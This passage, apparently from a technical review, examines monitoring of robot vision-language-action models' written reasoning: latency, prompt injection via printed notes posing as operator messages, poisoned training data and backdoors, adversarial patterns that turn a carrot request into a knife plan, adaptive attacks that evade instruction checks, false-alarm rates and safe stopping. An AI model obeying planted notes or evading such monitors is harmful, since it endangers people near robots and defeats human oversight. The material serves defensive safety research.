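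A text monitor has nothing to read in such a model. Because the vectors have a known meaning, engineers could perhaps build a monitor that compares the vector for a predicted image with the one computed from the image that later arrives, and raises an alarm if the two are very different. This comparison would detect an unexpected event only after it had happened, and it wouldn't show whether an expected outcome was dangerous.

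### Learning to write without writing

TacitVLA, published in October 2026, may be a greater threat to text monitoring because it keeps the benefits of written reasoning and removes only the wait. Lu and colleagues trained three versions of the same model. One learned no reasoning. Another writes its reasoning and then uses it to choose its actions. TacitVLA learns to write the same reasoning, but the part that produces the motion can't read it. With c for the images, the instruction and any other context, r for the trace and a for the action chunk, the difference is

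$$p(a \mid c, r) \quad \text{for written reasoning}, \qquad p(a \mid c) \quad \text{for TacitVLA}$$

Training on the text still changes how the model processes images, which can improve TacitVLA's actions. The results below are for arm tasks in LIBERO-Plus and driving in the simulator AlpaSim.

| | No reasoning | Written reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: time until the action is ready | 147 ms | 495 ms | 147 ms |
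| Arm: success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Car: time until the action is ready | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |
| Car: overall score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Car: drives with an at-fault collision | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |

The arm took 250 milliseconds to execute each batch of five commands. TacitVLA produced its next action within that time, but the arm would have had to wait for the version with written reasoning. TacitVLA performed almost as well on the main measures. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding that robots gain from reasoning mainly during training. The comparison is also better controlled, because the two reasoning versions differ only in whether the motion can depend on the text.

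The driving results are slightly less favourable to TacitVLA than its overall score suggests, because the safety evidence is mixed. Its rate of at-fault collisions was closer to that of the model without reasoning than to that of the model with written reasoning, but it had slightly fewer collisions in total than either. Lu and colleagues ran all their closed-loop tests in simulation, whereas Chen and colleagues found that writing the text helped more on a real robot with varied tasks.

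For the tasks in the table, TacitVLA writes nothing at run time. Lu and colleagues point out that it could still write its reasoning while the robot moves, which might help people interpret its behaviour. Monitoring that text would give little protection. If the text took 348 milliseconds, as it did in the other version, the arm would finish its 250-millisecond chunk before the text was complete. The car's text would be ready sooner, but at 15 metres a second the car would already have travelled about 2 metres. The text could not have influenced the motion in either case, so correcting it wouldn't change the current chunk. It could still help predict the motion, but only because both came from the same images and instruction.

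TacitVLA does need text for tasks that involve memory. If a robot has to press a button a certain number of times, the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has already made. The model therefore keeps a written list of the subtasks it has attempted and reads the list before each new action. It writes each entry while the robot is moving, so the time until an action is ready is

$$T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\; T_{\text{reason}} - T_{\text{exec}})$$

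where T_action is the time to compute the motion, T_reason the time to write the entry, and T_exec the time the robot takes to carry out its current actions. Writing causes a delay only if it takes longer than the movement. On a set of counting tasks, the model wrote an entry in 93 milliseconds while the robot moved for 800.

A monitor would have about 0.7 seconds left to check that entry before the model read it. The check would be worthwhile because the list affects what the robot does later. On the button task, TacitVLA succeeded 74.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the model that had neither the list nor the training on reasoning. Correcting an entry that wrongly recorded a press could prevent a mistake later in the task, but it would be too late to affect the movement already under way.

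### A written verdict that can stop the robot

Leap-VLA, published in November 2026, also keeps written reasoning out of the path from image to action, but uses it for a safety check. The model processes its input strictly in order, and the text comes after everything the fast half reads, so the text doesn't change what the fast half receives. The robot can act without waiting for the model to write anything.

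On one consumer GPU, this design made an action ready in 26.7 milliseconds, compared with 73.9 milliseconds when the whole model ran each time. The robot could therefore plan 26 times a second instead of 13.5. Average success on the four LIBERO suites was 96.3% when the slow half updated every half second and 94.5% when it updated every two seconds. Yang and colleagues also ran seven tasks on real robots, with 50 trials each. Success averaged about 90%, compared with 92% when the slow half ran at every step.

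The safety check addresses a common fault in robot models, which learn almost entirely from successful demonstrations and so have no examples of doing nothing. When Yang and colleagues asked their model for an object that wasn't there, it grabbed something else or knocked things over. To teach it to stay still, they created 240 training examples by pairing recordings with instructions that mentioned missing objects. They also trained it to write a short description of the scene and a verdict on whether the instruction fits. If the verdict is negative, the robot doesn't move.

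The verdict blocked 166 of 180 attempts with a mismatched instruction and let through all 20 attempts at possible tasks. In all 14 misses, some of the objects named in the instruction were present, and the robot stayed still anyway because of its other training. With only 20 attempts at possible tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, so the test measures detection more precisely than needless stops.

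An earlier version of the check blocked every attempt, even when the instruction was possible. All its examples of mismatched instructions came from one set of scenes, and it had learned to recognise those scenes instead of comparing the instruction with the objects. Yang and colleagues fixed this by adding examples of possible instructions for the same scenes.

Leap-VLA shows that written reasoning can be useful for safety even if it doesn't influence how the robot moves, as long as a verdict based on it can block the motion. The verdict depends on whether the instruction fits the scene. This suits a slow check, since the objects on a table usually change less quickly than the position of a hand. But the check is narrow, and would allow an instruction to put a phone in a bowl of water if both were on the table.

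## Hostile inputs that change the reasoning

Most of the bad traces described so far were the robot model's own mistakes. An outsider can also change a trace by altering what the model reads or editing the trace after the model writes it. The robot then works towards the outsider's goal, and the trace may still look ordinary.

The most direct defence is an instruction check, which tests whether the robot's written reasoning still matches what the user asked for. How well the check works depends on how the attacker gained access.

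### Four routes and the access they need

| What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The instruction | The software that carries commands to the model |
| Objects or writing in the camera's view | A moment in the room or beside the road, and for some attacks the model's weights as well |
| The training data | A way to add demonstrations to the dataset, or to supply a component that developers install |
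| The trace itself | Control of the software that passes the text from the reasoning stage to the action stage |

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of multi-robot systems, gives a compromised task queue and a corrupted call between programs as examples of how an attacker could gain access to the instruction.

Physical access is probably the easiest to get. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, assume only that a visitor leaves a printed label in the house. In their simulation, the label made a household robot go for the wrong object in 67.8% of the 59 attempts where they could rule out the robot's ordinary failures. This robot writes no reasoning trace, but it keeps a map of the room, and the wrong name for the object stayed on the map after the label had left the camera's view. A monitor that looked only at the current image would then find nothing wrong.

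Poisoned training data is harder to arrange and harder to notice. According to *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), altering 1% of the demonstrations made one robot model complete the attacker's task in 86.4% of attempts when a particular object was in view. The model still succeeded at 95.2% of its normal tasks, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes another version, in which the malicious part is a ready-made vision model between the robot's planner and its perception.

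The poisoned robot model in that experiment wrote no reasoning trace. For models that do write one, *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a precedent from text-only systems in which a poisoned model reasons correctly and then gives the wrong answer. A robot with this fault would pass every check on its text, and only a check on its motion would catch it. *TrustVLA* (2026) proposes a defence that monitors the model's internal activity for unusual patterns instead of relying on text. Its developers set the alarm level using only clean attempts, so they don't need an example of the attack.

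An attacker who can edit the trace does not need to enter the room or alter the image. Trinh and colleagues assumed this access when they swapped object names in DeepThinkVLA's traces. They point out that the usual safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to approve them, do not cover the trace. An attacker can alter other text inside the system in the same way. The attack in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) changed the written scene description given to a planner, which then chose a different object and completed the wrong task through sensible steps. The same effect appeared on a humanoid robot, although the researchers wrote that robot's scene descriptions by hand.

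### Garbled commands

An attacker with access to the instruction may not need to change its meaning. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo driving models on text with the kinds of errors that typing or speech recognition can introduce, without changing the camera images.

In tests on 50 clips in AlpaSim, random errors at every step pushed Alpamayo 1 well off its usual course in 72% of clips and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. The errors changed the meaning of the reasoning in 48% to 62% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the meaning the researchers measured. A clip counted if the change stayed above a threshold for several steps, so these are not rates of dangerous driving.

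Changes in the text were only weakly related to changes in driving. In a separate test on recorded scenes, where the attacker could try many versions of the text, the collision rate fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points when the attack changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning. The rate rose by 5.8 points to 15.6% when the attack changed the planned path. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the reasoning looked unusual would therefore have flagged many harmless changes, and it could have missed a dangerous path whose text had hardly changed.

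Teymoorianfard and colleagues wrote a simple defence, a program that removes stray characters and corrects words against a short vocabulary before the model reads the text. It cut the share of scenes in which an attacker could change Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%, and it adds almost no delay. It does not protect against altered meaning or altered images, and they did not test it against an attacker who knows about it. However, both models largely ignored malicious requests that were spelled correctly.

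Some errors affected the length of the trace instead. In the test on recorded scenes, an attacker could make Alpamayo 1 write a much longer trace in 24.8% of scenes and no trace at all in 4.7%. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines how writing in the camera's view can similarly slow a robot's reasoning. A longer trace leaves the monitor less time to check it, and an empty one contains nothing to check. It would be safest to treat both as failed checks.

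### Notes that a robot reads

A robot that can read may mistake a printed note for an instruction. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real robot's table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They asked three models to plan how to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket, and counted the attack as successful if the plan followed the note. This happened in 27.0% of trials for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. It never happened when the note wished the reader a nice day.

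Notes that only labelled part of the table never worked. Notes disguised as messages from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on how the user phrased the command. Attacks on Gemini succeeded more often when the command spelled out the sorting rule (41.2%) than when it did not (21.3%). Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

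The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, which is the most encouraging result for monitoring. Gemini, for example, explained that an operator's override had replaced the original instruction. The required format put the explanation after the plan, so the model was justifying a plan it had already written, but a monitor could still read the explanation before the robot moved. Models also mentioned notes without obeying them. GPT-4o followed 76.7% of the notes it mentioned, and Qwen followed only 20.7%.

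The researchers tried three defences. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again whether the plan follows the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all writing in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

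The second question is a form of instruction check. It failed mostly on notes that were worded as coming from some authority, probably because the model that wrote the plan also checked it, with the same note in its input. A monitor that receives only the command and the plan couldn't be misled by the note directly, but it also couldn't check whether the plan suits the scene.

Covering all writing works only if the robot doesn't need to read anything. A robot that can't read might run a microwave marked "out of use" or fetch the wrong medicine. *CHAI* (2025) reports that misleading signs redirected drones and driving agents with success rates of up to 93%, and concludes that filtering out text is effective only in highly constrained settings. A self-driving car, for instance, has to obey a road worker holding up a sign.

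Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested models on both useful and misleading signs. In their defence, one model reads the writing in the scene, a second decides whether it is a legitimate warning or a distraction from what the user wants, and a third then writes the plan. With this defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 100% of the useful signs, up from 45.3%, and 0.7% of the misleading ones, down from 5.5%.

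The step in which a model judges the writing is essential. When Chang and colleagues added only the reading step, Gemini followed 36.0% of the misleading signs, far more than with no defence. Pointing out a sign evidently makes the planner more likely to follow it. These figures appear to come from the part of the tests that used software agents that edit images, but they report that the defence also worked in a physical deployment.

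### A carrot request that becomes a knife plan

TRAP, a paper by Huang and colleagues, describes an attack that changes a robot's reasoning without changing the user's instruction. The attacker must place a printed pattern in the scene. Unlike a misleading note, the pattern means nothing to a person who sees it, and it can look like a tablecloth. The attacker generally also needs the model's weights, which are public for many robot models.

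In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 52.5% of trials on average, compared with 1.6% for a random pattern. The rate was 75.8% for GraspVLA, 48.1% for MolmoAct, and 33.7% for InstructVLA. InstructVLA is the only one of the three that reasons in words, while MolmoAct's reasoning includes a path drawn in the image. Moving the objects to new positions made almost no difference. Rewording the instruction lowered the attack's success rate against InstructVLA from 67.4% to 25.1% on one task, but barely lowered it against MolmoAct.

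In tests on a real robot arm running GraspVLA, the user asked for a carrot and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a knife. The attacker's pattern altered the reasoning at some point in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot picked up the knife in five. This is encouraging for a monitor, since the reasoning often went wrong even in trials where the attack failed. When the pattern was disguised as a tablecloth with objects standing on it, the robot picked up the knife in 17 of 50 trials.

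GraspVLA's reasoning consists of boxes and gripper positions, so suppose instead that the robot writes "pick up the knife" after the user has asked for a carrot. The checks discussed so far would give different results:

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction check | The trace and the user's request | Fails, because the user asked for a carrot |
| Scene check | The trace and the camera image | Passes, if there is a knife where the trace puts it |
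| Motion check | The trace and the planned motion | Passes, because the hand is heading for the knife |
| Plan screening | The plan and the safety rules | Depends on the rest of the plan |

A motion check like SEAL would even help the attacker, as it would with any harmful plan. Plan screening might stop a plan to push the knife towards someone. But picking up a knife is normal in a kitchen, and if the attacker wanted a potato instead of a carrot, there would be no danger to detect.

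Only the instruction check reliably rejects this trace, and only if it has the user's real request. If the attacker changed "carrot" to "knife" before the command reached the robot, the command the robot received would match the trace. The monitor therefore needs its own copy of the command, taken as close to the user as possible. An attacker with write access could also change the trace after the check, so the monitor has to examine the exact text that the action stage will use.

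### How well the instruction check works

Huang and colleagues checked each form of reasoning against the instruction in a different way. For GraspVLA, a separate object detector finds the object that the user named, and a program tests whether the robot's box surrounds that object. For MolmoAct, the program tests whether the drawn path fits the detected object's position. For InstructVLA, a small text model measures how similar the written subtask is to the instruction.

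| Form of reasoning | Attacks rejected | Harmless cases passed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (GraspVLA) | 92.5% | 87.0% | 202 ms |
| Drawn path (MolmoAct) | 87.4% | 77.0% | 114 ms |
| Subtasks in words (InstructVLA) | 91.9% | 86.1% | 3 ms |

Checking words took about 0.2% of InstructVLA's 1.3-second run time. But all three checks rejected 13% to 23% of harmless cases, which is too many for everyday use.

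A check based on similarity will probably always make some of these mistakes. If a user asks for a spoon, "open the drawer" may be the right subtask, although it shares almost no words with the request. A larger model can work out that spoons are kept in drawers. GPT-5 rejected all of the attacks on InstructVLA and passed 95.5% of the harmless cases. It was much slower, but it might be fast enough to run once per subtask. In these tests, the robot only had to pick something up and put it down. Both kinds of check might do worse on longer tasks, which have more subtasks that don't resemble the instruction.

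Rejecting the knife plan keeps the user safe, but the user still doesn't get a carrot. Other defences try to restore the robot's normal behaviour by countering the pattern, without reading any text. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that, under attack, the robot model OpenVLA completed 42% to 73% of its tasks with such a defence and 0% to 7% without it. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses the robot model's own attention to find the pattern, and reports success rates of 38% to 55% across four attacks. That is a big improvement on almost total failure, but the robot still fails about half the time.

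### Attackers who know about the check

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested their check against an adaptive attacker, who knew how it worked. Huang and colleagues had not designed their attack to get past their own checks. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam's check scores each of DeepThinkVLA's reasoning traces mainly on whether it names the same object as the instruction. Its AUC was 0.996 when a program simply swapped the object names, but 0.493, no better than guessing, against the adaptive attacker.

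On a simulated robot, the check flagged 5.5% of the altered traces, about the same as the 6.3% of clean traces it flagged by mistake. The attack still lowered the robot's success rate by eight percentage points, as much as the simple swap did. So the check's first score was near-perfect because the attacker was careless. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' result that their checks rejected 87% to 93% of attacks.

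Trinh and colleagues describe this as a limit of checks that match names, not as proof that all instruction checks fail. A model that judges the meaning of the whole trace, as GPT-5 did, might be harder to fool, but that would need testing against an attacker who knows the model is there.

### When the image misleads both the text and the motion

Disturbing the camera image can defeat a check on the text even if the attacker has never heard of it. With o for the image, ℓ for the instruction, r for the trace and a for the motion, let z be the robot model's internal version of the image. Then

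$$z = f(o), \qquad r \sim p(r \mid z, \ell), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid r, z, \ell)$$

The trace and the motion both depend on z, so an error in z can change both. If a disturbed image made the model mistake the knife for the carrot, it would write "pick up the carrot" and reach for the knife. The trace would match the user's request, and the motion would match the model's reading of the trace. Trinh and colleagues say this shared dependence is why comparing the model's outputs with one another reveals so little.

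Their own check compared the trace with the instruction, and disturbing the image changed its average score by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simpler explanation may be that DeepThinkVLA usually still named the right object when its motion went wrong.

The AUC on disturbed images ranged from 0.463 to 0.692. It was lowest under strong random noise, but the robot still completed 92.7% of its tasks, so there was hardly anything to detect. The result for a deliberate disturbance of moderate strength is more serious, because that disturbance cut success from 93.0% to 55.8%. With its threshold set to flag 10% of clean cases, the check caught only 19% of the disturbed ones.

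Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that a disturbed image can change a driving model's planned path while leaving its written reasoning word for word the same. A monitor therefore can't tell from unchanged text that a motion is safe, and has to examine the motion itself to catch this.

Trinh and colleagues added such a signal, which measured how unusual each motion was for the task. They tested it on recorded attempts under a stronger disturbance, 49.8% of which succeeded, and counted every stopped attempt as a failure. The success rate fell to 48.8% with the text check alone and 42.2% with the combined monitor. They conclude that no mixture of the two signals improved on having no monitor.

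By that scoring, though, no monitor could have improved on it, because stopping a robot never completes a task. For safety, it matters more which attempts the monitor stopped. The reported figures imply that the text check stopped about 6% of the attempts that would have failed, while the combined monitor stopped about 40% of those and about 15% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The combined monitor was still poor, but watching the motion clearly helped. It helped less when an attacker allowed for the motion signal.

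A monitor could also examine the scene with a separate vision model, since disturbances designed for one model often have less effect on another. In Chang and colleagues' tests, disturbed images controlled the model they were made for in about 94% of cases, but worked on a second model in at most 14% and on GPT-4o in about 1%. TRAP's patterns also lost more than half their effect on closely related versions of the same robot model. An attacker who knew which vision model the monitor used could presumably target both, though that would be harder than fooling one.

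Trinh and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and tested only one model of each type: one that writes its reasoning, one that reasons in numbers and one that does neither. Their monitors used only the models' outputs, so a monitor with access to the models' internal activity might do better.

### Text that both a monitor and an attacker can change

In the object-name experiments, correct text repaired much of the damage from a wrong instruction, and incorrect text made otherwise good behaviour worse. Trinh and colleagues treat both effects as one property of the model. If a monitor can steer the robot by rewriting its trace, anyone else who gets the same access can too.

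The results from TRAP fit this, though they cover only three models. GraspVLA followed its plan most closely when the plan and the instruction disagreed, and it was also the easiest to hijack. But acting on the trace also helps the defender, because an attacker who wants to change what the robot does will often have to change the trace, where a monitor can find the evidence. If the robot's motion depends mostly on the image, the attacker can change the motion without changing the trace.

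Removing the written reasoning wouldn't make the robot safe from these attacks. In Trinh and colleagues' comparison, the model that reasons in numbers did worst, completing 14.8% of its tasks under random image noise and none under the stronger deliberate disturbance. Under that disturbance, the model with no reasoning step completed 18.2%, and DeepThinkVLA, which reasons in text, completed 49.8%. The written reasoning may not explain DeepThinkVLA's higher score, because switching it off made no detectable difference to how the model coped with random noise, and the models differ in many other ways.

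Developers can keep much of the benefit of readable text without letting anyone edit it. Trinh and colleagues note that readability, permission to edit and vulnerability to tampering are separate properties of a system. A monitor that only stops the robot needs a faithful copy of the trace and the ability to block the motion. A monitor that makes corrections needs DeepThinkVLA's single call split in two, which creates a point where an outsider could replace the text. For a model that responds to corrections as unpredictably as DeepThinkVLA does, the ability to make them doesn't seem to justify that risk.

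## False alarms, safe stopping and the other safeguards

A monitor that only stops the robot avoids the risks of editing the robot's written reasoning. But every stop interrupts work, and some stops are dangerous. The operator therefore needs to know what share of alarms are real, which depends heavily on how rare bad traces are.

### Alarms when errors are rare

TRUST, the monitor that scores a trace as the model writes it, caught 86.4% of Alpamayo 1.5's incorrect driving traces and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. Nearly a quarter of the traces in Karnik and colleagues' test were incorrect, so about 73% of the alarms were right. Suppose instead that only one trace in 1,000 is bad and that the model writes two a second. Both figures are invented, but they give an idea of an hour's use:

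| | Bad traces | Good traces |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 7.2 | 7,193 |
| Flagged | 6.2 | 741 |
| Passed | 1.0 | 6,452 |

With b for the share of traces that are bad, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here 0.8% of alarms are real, or about one in 120. Catching every bad trace would raise that share only to about 1%, because nearly all the alarms come from good traces. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% while the monitor still caught as many bad traces as it does now.

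The alarms might disrupt the hour less than these figures suggest. Neighbouring traces resemble each other, so the 741 flagged traces could come from a few dozen episodes, each with repeated alarms about the same thing, such as a parked van. Karnik and colleagues also built their dataset from scenes where the model contradicted itself, and TRUST may make fewer mistakes on an empty road. But they counted incorrect traces, not dangerous ones, so some of the 6.2 correct alarms would concern harmless errors.

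An operator could also reduce alarms by changing the threshold, but the monitor would then miss more bad traces. Karnik and colleagues chose their threshold for balanced accuracy, which weights the two error rates equally however rare bad traces are. If one trace in 1,000 is bad, that choice is right only if missing a bad trace does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable for a robot carrying boiling water past a child, but not for a car that leaves too large a gap.

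### Fewer checks, a second opinion and milder responses

Checking less often is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. The arm in Lu and colleagues' tests took 7 to 11 seconds per subtask, so a monitor that checked once per subtask would make about 400 checks an hour instead of 7,200. The monitor could also pass each flagged trace to a slower, more accurate reviewer. The table assumes that TRUST's error rates also apply to subtasks, and that a hypothetical reviewer confirms 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, independently of the first monitor.

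| Arrangement | False alarms an hour | Bad text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every trace | 741 | 86% |
| Every trace, with a reviewer | 37 | 82% |
| Every subtask | 41 | 86% |
| Every subtask, with a reviewer | 2 | 82% |

Two false alarms an hour might be tolerable. But assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, since a reviewer looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake. Checking per subtask also doesn't make any single alarm more likely to be correct.

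The reviewer could be a person, but without an automatic reviewer, the per-subtask monitor would interrupt that person about every 90 seconds. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends weighing the value of asking for help against the response time and the burden on people. It also suggests that a robot unsure about a safety-critical fact first look from a better angle or make a small, limited test movement.

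A monitor can also have several levels of response. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built HD-Guard, which monitors a household robot on video. A small model labels each frame it checks green, yellow or red. Green lets the robot continue, with the small model checking one frame a second. Red stops the robot immediately. Yellow raises the rate to five frames a second and sends the recent frames to a larger model, which decides whether to step in. Meanwhile, the small model keeps watching and can still switch to red.

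A text monitor could work similarly, slowing the robot down while a reviewer reads a doubtful trace. An arm moving at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy, and everyone nearby has more time to react. A false alarm would then usually cause a few seconds of slow movement instead of a halt.

### Setting a threshold fairly

A comparison between two monitors means little if one of them stops the robot far more often than the other. Trinh and colleagues give a good example of this in their tests of a combined monitor for DeepThinkVLA. At each step t, the monitor calculated

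$$s_t = \alpha\,(1 - \varphi_t) + (1 - \alpha)\,\psi_t$$

where φ measures how well the reasoning trace agrees with the instruction, ψ measures how unusual the motion is for the task, and α sets the weight on the text. The monitor flags an attempt if the score ever exceeds a threshold τ.

Trinh and colleagues set τ using attempts with undisturbed camera images. They aimed to flag 8% of whole attempts, and tested the threshold on separate runs. Counting attempts instead of steps makes the target quite strict. If an attempt has 30 traces with independent errors, an 8% rate per attempt allows false alarms on only about 0.28% of traces.

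When text and motion were weighted equally and stopped attempts counted as failures, this threshold reduced the robot's normal task success by about 8 percentage points, and by 10 or more on two of the four task suites.

In a less careful comparison, the same combined monitor had beaten a text-only monitor by 24.6 percentage points. But the text-only monitor used a fixed threshold of 0.7, which stopped 40% to 67% of the undisturbed attempts. The combined monitor's apparent advantage came only from these false alarms. Trinh and colleagues rightly left this result out of their main findings.

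The fairer comparison isn't perfectly even either. The monitors all had the same 8% target for false alarms, but they flagged between 3.5% and 9.5% of undisturbed attempts, depending on the weights. With a threshold set on familiar simulated tasks, the false alarm rate could be much further from the target in someone's kitchen, so an operator would need to keep measuring it after installation.

### When stopping is dangerous

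Stopping is nearly always safe for an arm holding a sponge, but it can be dangerous in other situations. A humanoid in the middle of a step needs its motors to stay upright, so if the monitor cuts their power, it may fall on the person the monitor was meant to protect. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. An arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil may leave the pan tilted, or hold it over a lit burner until the oil catches fire.

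IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop: cutting power at once, braking before cutting power, and braking with the power left on. The humanoid needs the third, with its balance controller still running. None of the three is enough for the pan, because someone or something still has to put it down.

A safe fallback is therefore a short plan. With the pan, the robot might level it, lower it onto a particular cold burner and turn off the hot one. The robot needs a clear path to that burner and enough time to get there. The fallback also can't depend on the model whose trace the monitor has just rejected, since that model may have misread the whole scene. A simpler controller must be able to carry it out, using sensors that still work.

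The robot should have this plan ready before it needs it. Let F be the set of situations from which a tested fallback is available, and let x₀ to xₙ be the situations the robot is expected to pass through during the next action chunk. The monitor should approve the chunk only if

$$x_i \in F \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n$$

If the monitor then rejects the next trace, the robot can still fall back from wherever the approved chunk has left it. Before lifting the pan, for example, the robot would need to know that the cold burner was free to set it down on. If someone put a cutting board there during the movement, the robot would have to notice and choose another place, so the fallback also needs checking against new images.

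The danger of stopping also affects how seriously to take an alarm. If an alarm is real with probability p, ignoring a real one causes harm H, and stopping causes harm S but prevents H, then stopping is worthwhile only if

$$S < p\,H$$

If only one alarm in 120 is real, stopping for every alarm is worthwhile only if the danger is at least about 120 times as bad as the stop. Pausing a robot arm that is holding a sponge easily passes this test. Hard braking on a motorway usually wouldn't, although slowing gently or leaving a larger gap might. A monitor with many false alarms is therefore most useful on robots that can pause safely, and a car or a walking humanoid needs a much more accurate one.

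### Safeguards that do not read the text

A text monitor doesn't have to prevent every accident alone. The most dependable safeguards limit what the robot can do whatever its trace contains. A force limit stops the arm from pressing hard on a person, and a speed limit gives people time to move away. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot when a sensor detects someone too close. Leaving out margins for measurement error, the minimum distance is roughly

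$$D = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B$$

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards them, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while stopping. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that moves at 0.5 metres a second and stops in 0.3 seconds. With a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the distance is about 0.8 metres. With a monitor that takes 3.1 seconds, as HD-Guard does, it is about 7 metres, which is longer than most kitchens.

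These speed and force limits don't depend on what an object is for, so a slow, gentle arm can still put a phone in water or hand a child a knife. A vision-language model monitoring the robot on video might detect the danger even if the robot's own text doesn't mention it.

Pu and colleagues tested 16 such models on 438 short videos of household hazards, made with a video generator and a physics simulator. Annotators marked when each danger first became visible, when the harm could no longer be prevented, and when it occurred. The deadline for stepping in was 200 milliseconds before the second of these moments. The table shows when three models and HD-Guard gave warnings.

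| Warning | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | InternVL3.5-8B | HD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the danger was visible | 37.9% | 66.9% | 53.9% | 24.9% |
| In time to step in | 13.9% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 15.1% |
| In the last 200 ms | 9.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| After the point of no return | 9.1% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 15.8% |
| After the harm, or never | 29.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 32.2% |

Claude Opus 4.1 called 93.6% of the clips hazardous at some point, but only about one in six of its warnings came in the useful period. Every clip in the test contains a hazard, so a model that flags almost everything will eventually be right. For the same reason, the test can't measure the actual false alarm rate, which would require videos of robots working safely.

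HD-Guard gave fewer premature warnings than these three models, but it also missed the useful period about 85% of the time. Pu and colleagues suggest that its tendency to warn early, by 2.4 seconds on average, compensates for its 3.1-second delay. This argument is weak because the average lead is shorter than the delay, and an early warning in one clip does not offset a late one in another. HD-Guard's larger model also received only the last two frames, so in one clip it missed a hazard whose cause appeared only in earlier frames.

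Newer models may be better at this. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can watch raw video for spills and slips, and that it finds the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is much shorter than a delay of several seconds, but almost five times Pu and colleagues' 200-millisecond margin.

Another kind of monitor uses the robot model's internal activity. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the internal features of VLAs during successful and failed attempts, and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. The detector outputs one number for how likely the current attempt is to fail. It works on models that write nothing, such as OpenVLA, so it would still be available if developers removed written reasoning to save time. But it predicts task failure, not danger, so a robot smoothly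 lowering a phone into water as instructed would count as succeeding.

Google DeepMind compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. The layers work best when they miss different dangers. If a text monitor misses 14% of dangers and a video monitor misses 30%, together they would miss about 4% if their mistakes were independent. If both use the same camera and a cupboard door blocks its view, they may well miss the same danger, but the blocked view wouldn't affect a force sensor. Each monitor that can stop the robot also adds its own false alarms.

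### What standards and the law require

A safety function is something a machine does specifically to reduce a risk, such as stopping when a person enters its work area. ISO 13849, the standard for the control systems that carry out these functions, grades their reliability from performance level (PL) a to e. At PL d, a common requirement for industrial robots, the control system should have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. In the standard's category 3 design, a single fault must not disable the safety function.

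TRUST would miss about one bad trace an hour in the example above. That rate can't be compared directly with the performance levels, which mainly count equipment faults. The standard controls software errors through rules for writing and testing code. Still, a monitor that misses one bad trace in seven while working as designed falls far short of the reliability these levels are meant to provide. That reliability would also be hard to establish by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340 years on a single robot.

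ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, applies this kind of requirement to factory arms. Its 2025 edition makes the requirements for individual safety functions more explicit and includes the force, speed and separation rules for robots that work beside people. The standard doesn't cover household robots or cars, which have their own standards.

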